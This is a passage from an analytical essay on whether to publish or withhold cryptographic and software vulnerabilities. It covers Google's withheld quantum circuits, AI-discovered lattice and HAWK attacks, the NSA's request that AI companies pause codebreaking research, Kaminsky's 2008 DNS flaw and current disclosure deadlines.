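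The forgery weakened the evidence that outsiders had relied on for those two weeks. A count of zero gates was absurd, but Ryan could have chosen a believable number, and then nobody could have told his proof from an honest one by checking it. Until the fix, people who believed Google were relying mostly on its researchers' reputations, which the proof was supposed to make unnecessary.

Trail of Bits concluded that zero-knowledge proofs change what readers have to trust. They no longer have to trust experts in quantum circuits, but they do have to trust the programming language, the proof software and the people who wrote the test. Ryan found the bugs only because Google had published its testing program with good documentation. Keeping the circuits secret did little harm here because Google was open about nearly everything else.

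### The French circuits

On 1 June, two months after Google's announcement, André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria posted circuits that needed almost the same quantum resources. He published the full design and the code in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026). He said only that he was following earlier practice by making the result fully reproducible, and that Google's arguments for secrecy were outside his paper's scope.

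Schrottenloher worked out the secret without a leak. Gidney explained that the part of the elliptic-curve calculation that needs the most computing resources also appears in an unrelated quantum algorithm. Google's team had already published a paper with a better way of doing that part. *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026) dates that paper to October 2025. The team knew that readers of its earlier papers might work out the secret, and Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher on doing so.

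Other people soon went further in *ECDSA.Fail*, an open contest to improve circuits for the same step, which had more than 100 contributors and their AI agents. Its organisers included Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation, a co-author of Google's paper. Each circuit's score was its number of qubits multiplied by its number of Toffoli gates, and lower was better. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) report in *ECDSA.Fail* that by 26 July the best score was less than half that of Google's circuit. The contest task was somewhat easier than the step in a real attack, so the organisers also adapted the winning circuit for a real attack.

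| Circuit for the step that Google's proof covered | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits (withheld) | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Google, fewest gates (withheld) | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| French, fewest qubits (open) | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| French, fewest gates (open) | 1,446 | 1.9 million |
| Contest, adapted for a real attack (open) | 1,162 | 1.7 million |

Long and colleagues warn that the contest and the two papers counted resources differently, and that nobody has yet tested the adapted circuit as part of a complete attack. They published everything to support reproducible research and the move to post-quantum cryptography. Google had asked other teams to withhold such circuits, and within four months a co-author of Google's paper was helping to run a public competition to improve them.

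### Gidney's case for publishing

On the day Schrottenloher's paper appeared, Gidney concluded that Google's approach had been a mistake and that "we should just publish openly". He expected proofs like Google's to fail in future even when earlier papers had not revealed the secret.

One of Gidney's reasons was the attention effect. Quantum computing is a tiny field, and he thought announcing a secret solution could easily multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. He cited a public contest to improve these circuits as a direct consequence of the paper. But a large reduction in the resources needed to attack Bitcoin would have been news even if Google had published everything, and contestants would then have started from Google's circuits. The attention effect is a good reason to expect an announced secret to come out quickly, but it doesn't show that open publication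 would have left attackers any further behind.

Gidney also argued that knowing a solution exists can be most of the help a rival needs. He cited George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Google's proof also gave rivals the qubit and gate counts to aim for. The dates fit his argument reasonably well. Nobody published a match in the roughly ten months between Gidney's discovery and the announcement, but Schrottenloher did so within two months of the announcement.

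However, the October paper had been out for only five months when Google made its announcement, so some other researchers might soon have found the same circuits anyway. A Chinese group posted its own qubit-saving design days after the announcement and had presumably done most of the work before it. One case isn't enough to separate the effect of the announcement from progress already under way.

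Both arguments apply more strongly against announcing a secret than against keeping one. Open publication also attracts attention and shows that a solution exists, and it gives away the solution. If Google had said nothing, it would have avoided both problems, but defenders would have kept using estimates that were too high. The case for the proof therefore depends on how useful the new estimates were.

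Gidney's last main objection was that a proof identifies the people who know the secret, whom criminals or a hostile government could then threaten until they revealed it. The danger was remote in 2026, because no machine existed that could run the circuits. Gidney was more worried about a world with such machines, where he thought it would be "idiotic" to announce that you alone had a much more efficient attack. The objection is serious because the risk to those people is greatest when the secret is most valuable. Publishing the circuits removes that risk, since nobody needs to threaten anyone to get them.

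### What withholding could have achieved

Two months of secrecy did not directly protect anyone, because no quantum computer was yet large enough to run Google's circuits. To prevent a theft, the secret would have had to last until one was built. Even then, it would have helped only until machines could run the older published circuits, which need about twice as many logical qubits. That period might be short. Aaronson guessed that Google's result and another published at the same time might together bring an attack forward by about a year.

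If the first suitable machine is five years away and there is a 50% chance each year that someone rediscovers the circuits, the secret has about a 3% chance (0.5^5) of lasting until the machine exists. This assumption is far more favorable to secrecy than what actually happened. In the rough test, *s* (the share of harm that withholding would prevent) was close to zero, and the team seems to have known it.

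Progress elsewhere also made these circuits less important, and withholding them does nothing to slow that progress. The other result, from researchers at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) who had founded a company called Oratomic, was a design for a computer made of individual atoms. They estimated that 26,000 atoms could break elliptic-curve cryptography in a few days. In October the company Alice & Bob estimated that 22,593 of its own type of qubit could break a standard RSA key in about three days (Rehman, 2026, *Alice & Bob Estimates 22,593 Qubits to Break RSA-2048*). These figures assume hardware that nobody has built, so they are not directly comparable with Google's.

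Defenders acted before anyone had published the circuits. On 7 April Cloudflare, which protects a large share of internet traffic, brought its deadline for preparing for quantum computers forward to 2029. Symbolic Software advised its clients to build all new systems with post-quantum cryptography, despite reservations about evidence it could not fully check. It reasoned that moving too early would waste some engineering effort, but moving too late could permanently expose data and keys.

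It is hard to say how much of this was due to the proof. Ostrovsky reported that Cloudflare made its decision in response to both the Google and Caltech papers. Google had announced its own 2029 target on 25 March, before either paper came out. Some cryptographers might also have believed the numbers without a proof. One contributor to Simon's thread found them unsurprising because they resembled estimates for RSA that Gidney had published in full the year before.

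Still, defenders mainly needed the estimates, which Google could provide without the circuits. According to Quanta Magazine, the Caltech paper was hard for outsiders to evaluate because it was vague about some important steps in error correction. Google's proof at least let outsiders check the part Google had hidden, once the bugs were fixed.

The open circuits included Schrottenloher's version for a wider range of elliptic curves, which needs about 50% more gates than his version for Bitcoin's curve. It gave people protecting systems that use those curves a figure that others could reproduce. Ivezic, whose company sells advice on quantum risk, wrote that security teams could now use the estimates with confidence. Google could have given security teams much of this information in March.

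Publishing the circuits would probably have been slightly better, because withholding them had little chance of preventing harm and made the result harder to check and use. But the two-month delay did little harm, because defenders already had the main numbers.

The circuits were unusually easy to rediscover because the researchers who withheld them had already published the key idea, and withholding them would have been useful only if they stayed secret for years. A zero-knowledge proof could be much more useful for a flaw that developers can fix in a few weeks, perhaps including some of the weaknesses that AI systems have begun to find in encryption. Trail of Bits recommends publishing the details, typically 30 days after a fix becomes available, because defenders need them.

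## Attacks on encryption, published and withheld, 2024–2026

The first post-quantum cryptography methods that the US government chose as standards mostly rely on *lattices*, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. As far as anyone knows, finding the grid point nearest to a given position is very hard, even with a quantum computer, but nobody has proved it. Cryptographers trust lattices because many people have tried and failed to break them, but that record is weak evidence of security unless people who find attacks disclose them.

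Between April 2024 and November 2026, researchers published three attacks on lattice methods, one of which turned out to be wrong. In 2026, researchers at the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in cryptography that already protects the internet. The companies told the US government and kept the details secret.

### Chen's attack, April 2024

On 10 April 2024 Yilei Chen, a cryptographer at Tsinghua University, posted *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* on a public preprint server. Chen claimed to have found a fast quantum algorithm for *learning with errors*, the problem of solving a set of equations whose answers are all slightly wrong. Most lattice encryption relies on some version of this problem. The claimed algorithm did not apply to the schemes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was about to make US standards, but if correct, it would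 have badly damaged confidence in lattice encryption.

Specialists spent the next week checking the algorithm in public. On 18 April Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found an error in its ninth and last step. Chen confirmed the error the same day, added a note about not knowing how to fix it, and gave up the main claim.

The only support for this hazard was an argument, which was wrong. Publishing the argument caused eight days of worry. The botulinum researchers mistakenly believed for more than a year that nothing could treat their toxin, partly because so few people could test that belief.

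A private check might have missed Chen's error. If only two of a hundred specialists who read the paper closely could have spotted the mistake, a panel of five drawn at random from the hundred would include neither of them about 90% of the time. A real panel would be better chosen, but Wu was a doctoral student at the time and might not have been considered.

### HAWK, July 2026

HAWK was a lattice method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, and a candidate to become a US standard. On 28 July 2026 Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers measure strength in bits. If a method's strength fell from 128 bits to 64, for example, breaking it would take 2^64 steps instead of 2^128, and a well-funded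 attacker could do it.

HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com, a news site about quantum security. The decision to publish was easy because nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack endangered no one, and because NIST runs its competitions to find such flaws before anybody depends on the winner.

HAWK had survived two years of expert review before the model found the flaw in 60 hours, with about $100,000 of usage. Any group with a comparable model could probably have afforded to find it too, so flaws of this kind may not stay secret for long.

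### The lattice papers of November 2026

Anthropic's next published results concerned lattice standards already in use. On 16 November it shared them with several outside cryptographers, members of what became the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). CIRG has 21 members, mostly academics, and describes its job as advising on how to disclose a break and communicate with those affected. It launched on 29 November. Otto (2026) reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that people online were already speculating about AI breakthroughs by then. Anthropic published the papers on 30 November.

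This was a two-week embargo with tiered access, close to the private check preferred under the rough test. Anthropic chose who saw the results early, but the reviewers published their own conclusions, which anyone could then compare with the papers.

The main result is a quantum algorithm for attacking *module lattices*, which have a repeating structure that makes encryption more efficient. Two NIST standards rely on them: ML-KEM, which sets up encryption keys, and ML-DSA, which is for signatures. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time, ignoring smaller factors, as

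n^(poly(k) × log n)

where n is the size of each structured component, k is the number of components and poly(k) is some polynomial in k. If the exponent were just log₂ n, doubling n from 256 to 512 would raise the attacker's cost from 2^64 to 2^81. For an attack whose cost grows exponentially, which is what cryptographers had expected, doubling n would square the cost. Making n bigger therefore adds much less security than people thought.

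ML-KEM and ML-DSA, however, keep n at 256 and gain strength by increasing k, and the computation the new attack requires rises steeply with k. The reviewers estimated that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the smallest versions of the two standards. Designers meant the smallest ML-KEM to be about as hard to break as a cipher with a 128-bit key, so an attacker would do far better with older methods, though these are also infeasible in practice.

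Keegan Ryan, who had forged Google's proof earlier in the year, agreed that the algorithms do not break lattice cryptography (Ryan, 2026, in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*). Anthropic still said the work lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. The reviewers expected someone to improve the attack soon, but could not tell whether improvements would make the actual standards any easier to break.

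Anthropic found no better quantum attack on lattices without the special structure, and no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. The reviewers counted this as meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are safe. They asked AI companies to report which attacks they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent on each, because others can learn from a strong model's failed attacks only if the results are shared.

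The main paper's title leaked during the embargo. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive who had been briefed, posted a hash commitment to it. According to Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, Michael DeBono then had AI models guess plausible titles until one matched the hash. A hash hides only what is hard to guess, so Hoskinson could have prevented this by adding a long string of random characters to the title before hashing it.

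The title was more alarming than the paper. Before seeing the paper, Aaronson wrote that the structured problems could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers, although he understood the algorithm to be impractical. After the paper came out, he added a correction, which Michael Tsai (2026) quotes in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*. The computation required also grew exponentially with the number of components, so the effect on real encryption might depend heavily on whether anyone can remove that obstacle. Since the title misled a leading expert, ordinary readers have little chance of judging a withheld result from an outline.

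### The findings that stayed secret

Much of what people know about the withheld weaknesses comes from anonymous sources, whose accounts do not match in every detail. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks between the Trump administration and the AI companies began in the summer of 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. VandeHei wrote that the companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

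The NSA reportedly responded by asking the companies to pause. Two people told Reuters that all three had done so, in a story that The Jerusalem Post carried as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. One of them said that Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October, and both said that Google's work had almost stopped in November. VandeHei was not sure that every company had complied. The New York Times first reported the request on 3 December. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarised the newspaper's account, in which the agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with it.

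AI had recently helped prove results in many areas of mathematics but not in cryptography, and by late November some outsiders suspected secrecy (Cook 2026, *Cryptography in the Age of AI*). The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov had drawn the same inference in 1942, when he noticed that American papers on fission had stopped. Cook was unconvinced, because an attack needs a new idea, whereas most of the celebrated proofs confirmed what mathematicians already believed. The suspicion turned out to be right, though Cook's objection was fair given the evidence he had.

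On 2 December, the NSA told operators of national security systems, which handle classified information, to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The same day, it issued a calmer statement with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House cyber office, and eight technology companies endorsed the guidance. NIST published a short statement on 3 December, and British officials confirmed an undisclosed discovery.

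On 5 December the two companies described their findings in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published by Anthropic (2026). They said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models and had promptly reported them to the government. They did not mention a pause. On 6 December Reuters reported that the NSA was considering further rules, including security clearances for sensitive work and a first look at significant findings.

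The public therefore knows that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and affect some cryptography in current use. The companies also said that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the published lattice papers. Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected algorithms, described the methods or said exactly when the weaknesses were found. Derek Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, pointed out that they have not said whether the findings break the affected standards or only weaken the assumptions behind them.

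The list of methods that the NSA told operators to remove is poor evidence of what the companies found, though some outsiders have tried to infer the findings from it. Matishak and Martin (2026) observed in *Feds* that the guidance does not describe those methods as broken and that none of them are approved for national security systems. The NSA therefore had reason to want them removed regardless of what the companies found.

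### How serious the threat is

The NSA advised operators that the discoveries, alongside existing concerns about quantum computing, presented "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" (reproduced in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The NSA and the two other agencies said in their joint statement that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (according to Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

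Both statements can be true, although they sound contradictory. The NSA was describing the size of a threat that included quantum computers. The joint statement covered only the new discoveries and addressed the timing and reach of the threat they posed. It ruled out only a threat that was both immediate and widespread, so the threat could still be immediate for a few targets, or widespread but years away. The companies were somewhat more reassuring, saying that the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public".

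The NSA was also addressing a different audience, people who guard secrets that must last for decades. It warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read once they can decrypt them. Someone whose card payment is no longer sensitive after a week can reasonably ignore an attack that is five years off, but a diplomat whose messages must stay secret until 2050 has a reason to change systems now.

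The companies' plans are more informative than either phrase. Anthropic and OpenAI said they would move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027 rather than several years later, and would finish critical systems earlier. Companies rarely rush a change like that over a remote danger, although these two also had reason to set a public example. NIST said it would soon publish a faster timetable for retiring the older standards.

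The vagueness caused problems in the meantime. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, reported that cryptocurrencies plunged, shares in cybersecurity companies soared, and a US official felt the need to say that nobody was draining bank accounts. The privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, worried that panic would push organisations into a rushed upgrade that could take down important systems. Publishing the details would have eased some of these problems but might have made the others much worse.

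### Careful disclosure and slower research

The companies have decided both whether to publish what they found and whether to keep looking, and people often confuse the two decisions. The companies and the government broadly agree about publication. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models. They are also adding safeguards to stop those models from helping users develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

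The companies are less united about further research. In their joint statement, they argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast released the next day that the government was right to decide how such work is done and who sees the results.

VandeHei reported that some intelligence officials thought China might steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. This is the best argument for pausing the research, because a pause would leave no new results to steal. Restricting publication does not stop a spy who already has access to a company's network, and the companies are largely responsible for their own security.

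Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who shared the 2012 Turing Award, made the opposite case in a *Fortune* article, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). She supported careful disclosure, particularly where people need time to assess a discovery and install a defence, but thought that slowing discovery itself would not stop adversaries from finding the same things. She has a commercial interest in the field because she co-founded a company that sells products for computing on encrypted data, a technique that generally relies on lattices, but her argument does not depend on that interest.

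The disagreement is largely about how far behind the adversaries are. A pause removes their best option, theft, if they would need many years to find the weaknesses themselves. If they are only months behind, it mostly gives them time to catch up. The modest cost of the HAWK attack supports Goldwasser's view, although a rival would also need a model as good as Anthropic's.

AI has only just begun to test the lattice standards that the government is telling everyone to move to, and a long pause would also delay that testing. This seems to me the decisive reason not to stop altogether.

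If Anthropic had stopped before its November papers, people would now be adopting ML-KEM without knowing that its structure helps a quantum attacker. A small team working with the NSA could continue such tests, but the agency also breaks codes, and outsiders would have to trust it to report what it found.

The proposed rules could go further than the voluntary review of around 1980, in which authors could ignore the NSA. Reuters could not establish whether the new rules would be compulsory, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them.

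### Why three were published and one was not

| Result | In use? | Evidence available to outsiders | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, 2024 (published) | Related methods were coming into use | A full argument, soon refuted | Few standardised alternatives |
| HAWK, 2026 (published) | No | An attack that led the designers to withdraw it | Other signature methods |
| Module lattices, 2026 (published) | Yes | Full papers and an outside review | Few standardised alternatives |
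| Undisclosed weaknesses, 2026 (withheld) | Yes | Statements by the companies and governments | Post-quantum standards, not yet installed everywhere |

Whether a scheme was in use explains why the HAWK attack was published and the undisclosed weaknesses were withheld. It cannot explain why Anthropic published the lattice papers, because ML-KEM was already protecting a good deal of web traffic at the time. The strength of the evidence does not explain the decisions either, since Chen published the weakest of the four claims and Anthropic published two strong ones.

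Withholding an attack is more useful when users have a replacement to switch to. Users of the weakened cryptography have one, so a warning without details is enough to prompt them to migrate, and secrecy can give them time to finish. Users of module lattices have fewer alternatives, and cryptographers need the details of the attack to develop more. CIRG asked NIST to give priority to standards based on other kinds of mathematics. But having a replacement doesn't make withholding necessary. HAWK had replacements too, and Anthropic published the attack on it.

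The best explanation for the four cases is that the decision to publish or withhold depended on both whether the encryption was in use and how much computing power an attack would need. Nobody could use the lattice algorithm in its current form against a real system, whereas VandeHei's sources thought that enough computing power might turn the secret work into a real attack. This explanation is tentative because it relies on an anonymous account of the most important case. Government involvement alone does not explain the difference, because Anthropic also showed officials the lattice results before publishing them.

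### What outsiders would need

The most useful missing fact is how much computing power an attack would need today, and how quickly that amount has been falling. The companies could give a broad range without naming an algorithm. An attack that would take all the world's computers a century calls for a different response from one that a government could run next year. The official statements are compatible with a wide range of estimates.

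Outsiders also need to know whether Anthropic and OpenAI found the same weaknesses. The companies said they had found weaknesses "separately", which could mean the same ones or different ones. If both found the same flaw within a few months of each other, a third group may soon find it too.

Nobody has said when the secrecy will end. Under an executive order of June 2026, federal agencies must move high-value assets to post-quantum cryptography by 2030 or 2031, depending on the use (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, 2026). If there is a 50% chance each year that someone rediscovers the weaknesses, the secret has about a 70% chance of lasting until mid-2027, when the two companies expect to have moved their own systems, but only about a 6% chance of lasting until the end of 2030. On that guess, secrecy is a reasonable way to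 protect systems during a migration only if the migration is fast.

A proof that withholds the details, like Google's, would be harder to provide here because it would have to name the algorithm with the secret weakness. Google could say openly which curve its circuits attacked. The companies could more easily publish hash commitments to their dated reports, adding enough random text to prevent guessing. The commitments would reveal nothing now, but would later let people check what each company knew and when.

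None of this would replace independent experts who have read the findings and can state a conclusion in public. Soghoian understood that the cryptographers who know the details have promised secrecy and risk losing access if they speak. He wanted the government to brief more cryptographers and let them talk, and to have NIST rather than the NSA speak on its behalf. The reviewers of the lattice papers were free to speak, and within a day of publication they had explained why a frightening title did not mean anyone should stop using the standards.

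## Software flaws kept secret until a fix

People who find a flaw in software can usually test whether it is dangerous without hurting anyone, by attacking a copy of the program on their own computer. The flu researchers of 2012 had no similarly harmless test, and outsiders still have no evidence of this kind about the encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI are keeping secret.

Researchers came to rely on demonstrations partly because software companies would not act without them. In the 1990s, someone who privately reported a flaw often got no reply, or was told that the problem was only theoretical. When Microsoft said this about one flaw, the Boston hacker group L0pht answered with the slogan "Making the theoretical practical since 1992". A working attack proved that a flaw was real, but building one took skill. In the RAND Corporation study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon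 and Bogart (2017) found that one private group needed a median of 22 days to turn a known flaw into a reliable attack.

Some researchers practised *full disclosure*, publishing everything at once on mailing lists such as Bugtraq. This forced companies to respond and let users protect themselves, but it also gave criminals the attack on the same day. One of the main arguments for openness, given in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025), is that the danger lies in the flaw itself, so hiding a particular attack does not stop someone else from finding another. That is true, but publication still affects how many people can use the flaw and how soon.

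Coordinated disclosure became the compromise, usually with a deadline, because a vendor with unlimited time can go back to ignoring the report. In 2000 the CERT Coordination Center, which passes reports from finders to vendors, set a 45-day deadline. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, chose 90 days when it started in 2014. No committee has to approve publication. One person's power to release a secret causes the unilateralist's curse, but here it makes vendors act.

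### Dan Kaminsky's flaw, 2008

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns a name, such as a bank's web address, into the numerical address of a computer. In early 2008 Dan Kaminsky, a researcher at the security company IOActive, found a way to make DNS give false answers, which could have sent a bank's customers to an impostor.

Kaminsky took the problem to Paul Vixie, who had long worked on the most widely used DNS software. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet*, Kaminsky needed 20 seconds to explain it and another 20 to answer Vixie's objections. Vixie then told him never to repeat it over an unsecured mobile phone. The argument alone convinced Vixie because he knew the system well enough to check it on the spot.

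The flaw was in the design of DNS, so it affected every major vendor's product, as eWeek's *DNS Flaw Leaves Major Internet Security Hole* reported. A vendor that fixed its own product first might have alerted attackers to the weakness in everyone else's. On 31 March, 16 researchers met secretly at Microsoft's Redmond campus and agreed to release a patch for all platforms together. The CERT Coordination Center contacted about 150 vendors, first with a survey that gave no details and then with a technical message. Schneier pointed out in *The DNS Vulnerability* that Kaminsky had to describe the flaw to vendors like Microsoft and Cisco because they had no other reason to believe him.

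On 8 July the vendors released the patch and Kaminsky announced that the flaw existed. He planned to explain it a month later at Black Hat, a security conference. He asked other researchers not to speculate in public until then, and offered to share the stage with anyone who worked out the flaw and told him privately. The patch revealed little about the flaw. Securosis (2008), a security research firm that interviewed Kaminsky, called this a strange situation, because a fix normally shows an expert what was wrong.

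Several specialists doubted Kaminsky. Thomas Ptacek of Matasano Security suspected that he had found an old weakness and given it a new name. Kaminsky briefed Ptacek and another doubter, Dino Dai Zovi, by telephone, and within about a day of the announcement both said publicly that he was right. This private check was quick, but it depended on the outsiders not leaking what he told them.

On 21 July Thomas Dullien, a researcher known as Halvar Flake, published a largely correct guess at the flaw. Kaminsky had not briefed him. Dullien thought a ban on speculation gave the public a false sense of safety, since attackers would ignore the ban. Matasano then confirmed the guess on its blog. The company told Prince, a reporter for eWeek, that the post "was posted in error". It removed the post, but other sites had already copied it.

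CircleID, a news site about internet infrastructure, kept a timeline of what followed. Attack code appeared on 23 July, two days after the leak, and reports of possible first attacks came on 28 July. By 30 July one of the code's creators had fallen victim to it. Kaminsky gave his full explanation on 6 August.

Many organisations had patched by then, but far from all. By Kaminsky's count, more than four-fifths of visitors to his online checking tool had vulnerable servers in the first days, and about half did in the week of the leak. People who test their servers are probably quicker than most to fix them. *DNS May Be Patched, but Danger Still Lurks* (Jackson, 2008) reported Kaminsky's claim at Black Hat that hundreds of millions of servers had protection, and that 70% of the Fortune 500 companies had at least run tests.

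Kaminsky's attack stayed secret for about six months as more people learned of it, and then for another 13 days after the public knew there was something to find. The secrecy around Google's quantum circuits followed a similar pattern in 2026. Secrecy was much more useful in Kaminsky's case because his attack worked on existing computers and stayed secret until there was a patch. Releasing the patch without announcing the flaw might have kept the details hidden for longer, but fewer people would have hurried to install it.

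### How often someone else finds the same flaw

The value of an embargo depends heavily on how often someone else finds the same flaw independently. Two 2017 studies produced quite different estimates of this rate.

Ablon and Bogart had rare access to the records of a private group that developed attacks and kept them secret. The records covered more than 200 attacks and the flaws they exploited. In a typical year, other people found and disclosed about 5.76% of the flaws that were still secret. The attacks remained usable for an average of 6.9 years.

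Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used software projects' records of more than 2,600 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity. They found that 12.7% of the flaws had at least two independent finders. Earlier estimates of this share had ranged from 1% to 9%.

| Study | Sample | Share found again by someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart | More than 200 secret attacks, 2002–2016 | 0.87% in 90 days, 5.76% in a year, 40% over 14 years |
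| Herr and colleagues: Chrome | 1,798 flaws | 10.8% |
| Herr and colleagues: Firefox | Several hundred flaws | 14% |
| Herr and colleagues: Android | 352 flaws | 21.9% |
| Herr and colleagues: OpenSSL | 57 flaws | 3.5% (two flaws) |

The rates differ largely because the studies used different samples. Bug hunters who report to Google or Mozilla often use the same automated tools on the same popular products, so they find the same flaws. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private attack developers look for different flaws and use different methods. The gap is wider over short periods. Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. For Chrome, that implies someone else found roughly 6% of serious flaws within a month, compared with under 1% in 90 days for the private collection.

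Neither study measured how often a hostile government or criminal finds a flaw and keeps it secret. Herr and colleagues could see only people who reported flaws, and they stopped counting reports of each flaw once it became public. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* made a similar point about the RAND study and added that its sample was small and possibly unusual. Logan Brown, an attack seller at Exodus Intelligence, told Motherboard that in his experience flaws stayed secret for about one year on average (*Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*).

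Herr and colleagues had to correct their figures. Their first version, published in July 2017, included duplicate Chrome reports that Google's testing system had generated. Herr and Schneier (2017) explained this within weeks in *What You See Is What You Get*. The first version had also applied its rates to the secret flaws held by the National Security Agency, although the data could not support doing so. Commenters could challenge the Chrome figures because the bug database was open to them. Outsiders had much less chance of finding a similar mistake in the RAND study, whose records came from a group that kept its attacks secret.

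These figures are now mostly of historical interest, because AI models have made flaws much easier to find. Good replacements are hard to find. Anthropic and Project Zero both say that rediscovery has become more likely, but neither has published a rate. In September 2026 Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them (Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). His count shows that other people were finding the same flaws, but it can't be used to calculate a rate, because Anthropic reveals few flaws before somebody fixes them.

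### Shorter deadlines

Project Zero changed its policy in November 2026. Since 2021 it had given vendors 90 days to fix a flaw, plus 30 days for users to install the fix. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) announced that the team would publish 90 days after reporting a flaw, with no extra time. The limit falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

Rediscovery was one reason, and another was that attackers with AI models can now work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so the extra 30 days gave users a "false sense of secrecy". Kaminsky's plan in 2008 relied on the same 30-day interval. Project Zero also finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it no longer has time to negotiate over each one. With a few exceptions, it will therefore publish on the deadline whether or not the vendor has fixed the flaw.

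Vendors told Project Zero that cutting the deadline immediately would expose users while vendors were still speeding up their repairs. They also warned that companies might fix the flaws Project Zero reported before worse ones, or give up on deadlines they could not meet. Silvanovich partly agreed and so phased in the change.

Anthropic followed three days later with *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), which cut its disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for flaws of high or critical severity and to 45 for others, starting with reports made in January 2027. It kept exceptions for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure.

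The two policies treat severity differently. Silvanovich argues that severity should not affect the deadline, because a serious flaw is no more likely than a minor one to be available to attackers. But each month of delay does more harm when the flaw is serious, which supports Anthropic's shorter window for such flaws. Severity also makes a missed deadline worse, because publishing a serious flaw without a fix gives attackers something more useful, so Anthropic's approach makes sense only if severe flaws get fixed faster.

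### Announcing a flaw without describing it

Since July 2025, Project Zero has also published an early notice about a week after it reports a flaw. The notice includes the names of the vendor and product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. Other companies that build on the affected software then know to expect a fix, so they can pass it on to their own users sooner.

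Such a notice could draw attackers to the product, as Kaminsky's announcement drew researchers to DNS. The risk is probably smaller here, since people already assume that a large program contains undiscovered flaws. Kaminsky had revealed that one system had a single severe flaw affecting nearly every vendor, which was much more useful to anyone trying to guess the flaw. Still, a product name and a date narrow the search somewhat, and cheap AI searches may make those details more valuable.

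In April 2026, Anthropic launched a programme to find and fix flaws in important software using Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release generally. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said it was publishing hash commitments, a kind of cryptographic fingerprint, for unfixed flaws and would reveal the details after a fix. By November, its public ledger held 7,349 of these commitments.

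According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each hash covers a document with the flaw's description, its location and the steps to reproduce it. At first the ledger shows only the hash and a date. Anthropic adds the status and estimated severity once it has told the program's maintainers. When the disclosure window closes, it names the project and reveals the document. Nobody is likely to guess a document that detailed, whereas a short title gave away Anthropic's main lattice paper during its embargo.

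The dates in the ledger can be earlier than the dates the hashes were published. Anthropic (2026) notes that the ledger dates come from its own records. Garrity found that the ledger had received only two bulk updates by September, so outsiders can't verify the earlier date for many flaws.

By November, Anthropic had marked 1,654 entries as duplicates and withdrawn another 419, together about 28% of the ledger. Bruce Schneier complained in June that the company was asking people to trust it while almost none of the flaws had been patched (Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). The commitments can eventually address part of that complaint, but only for flaws whose details Anthropic later publishes.

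### More reports than anyone can check

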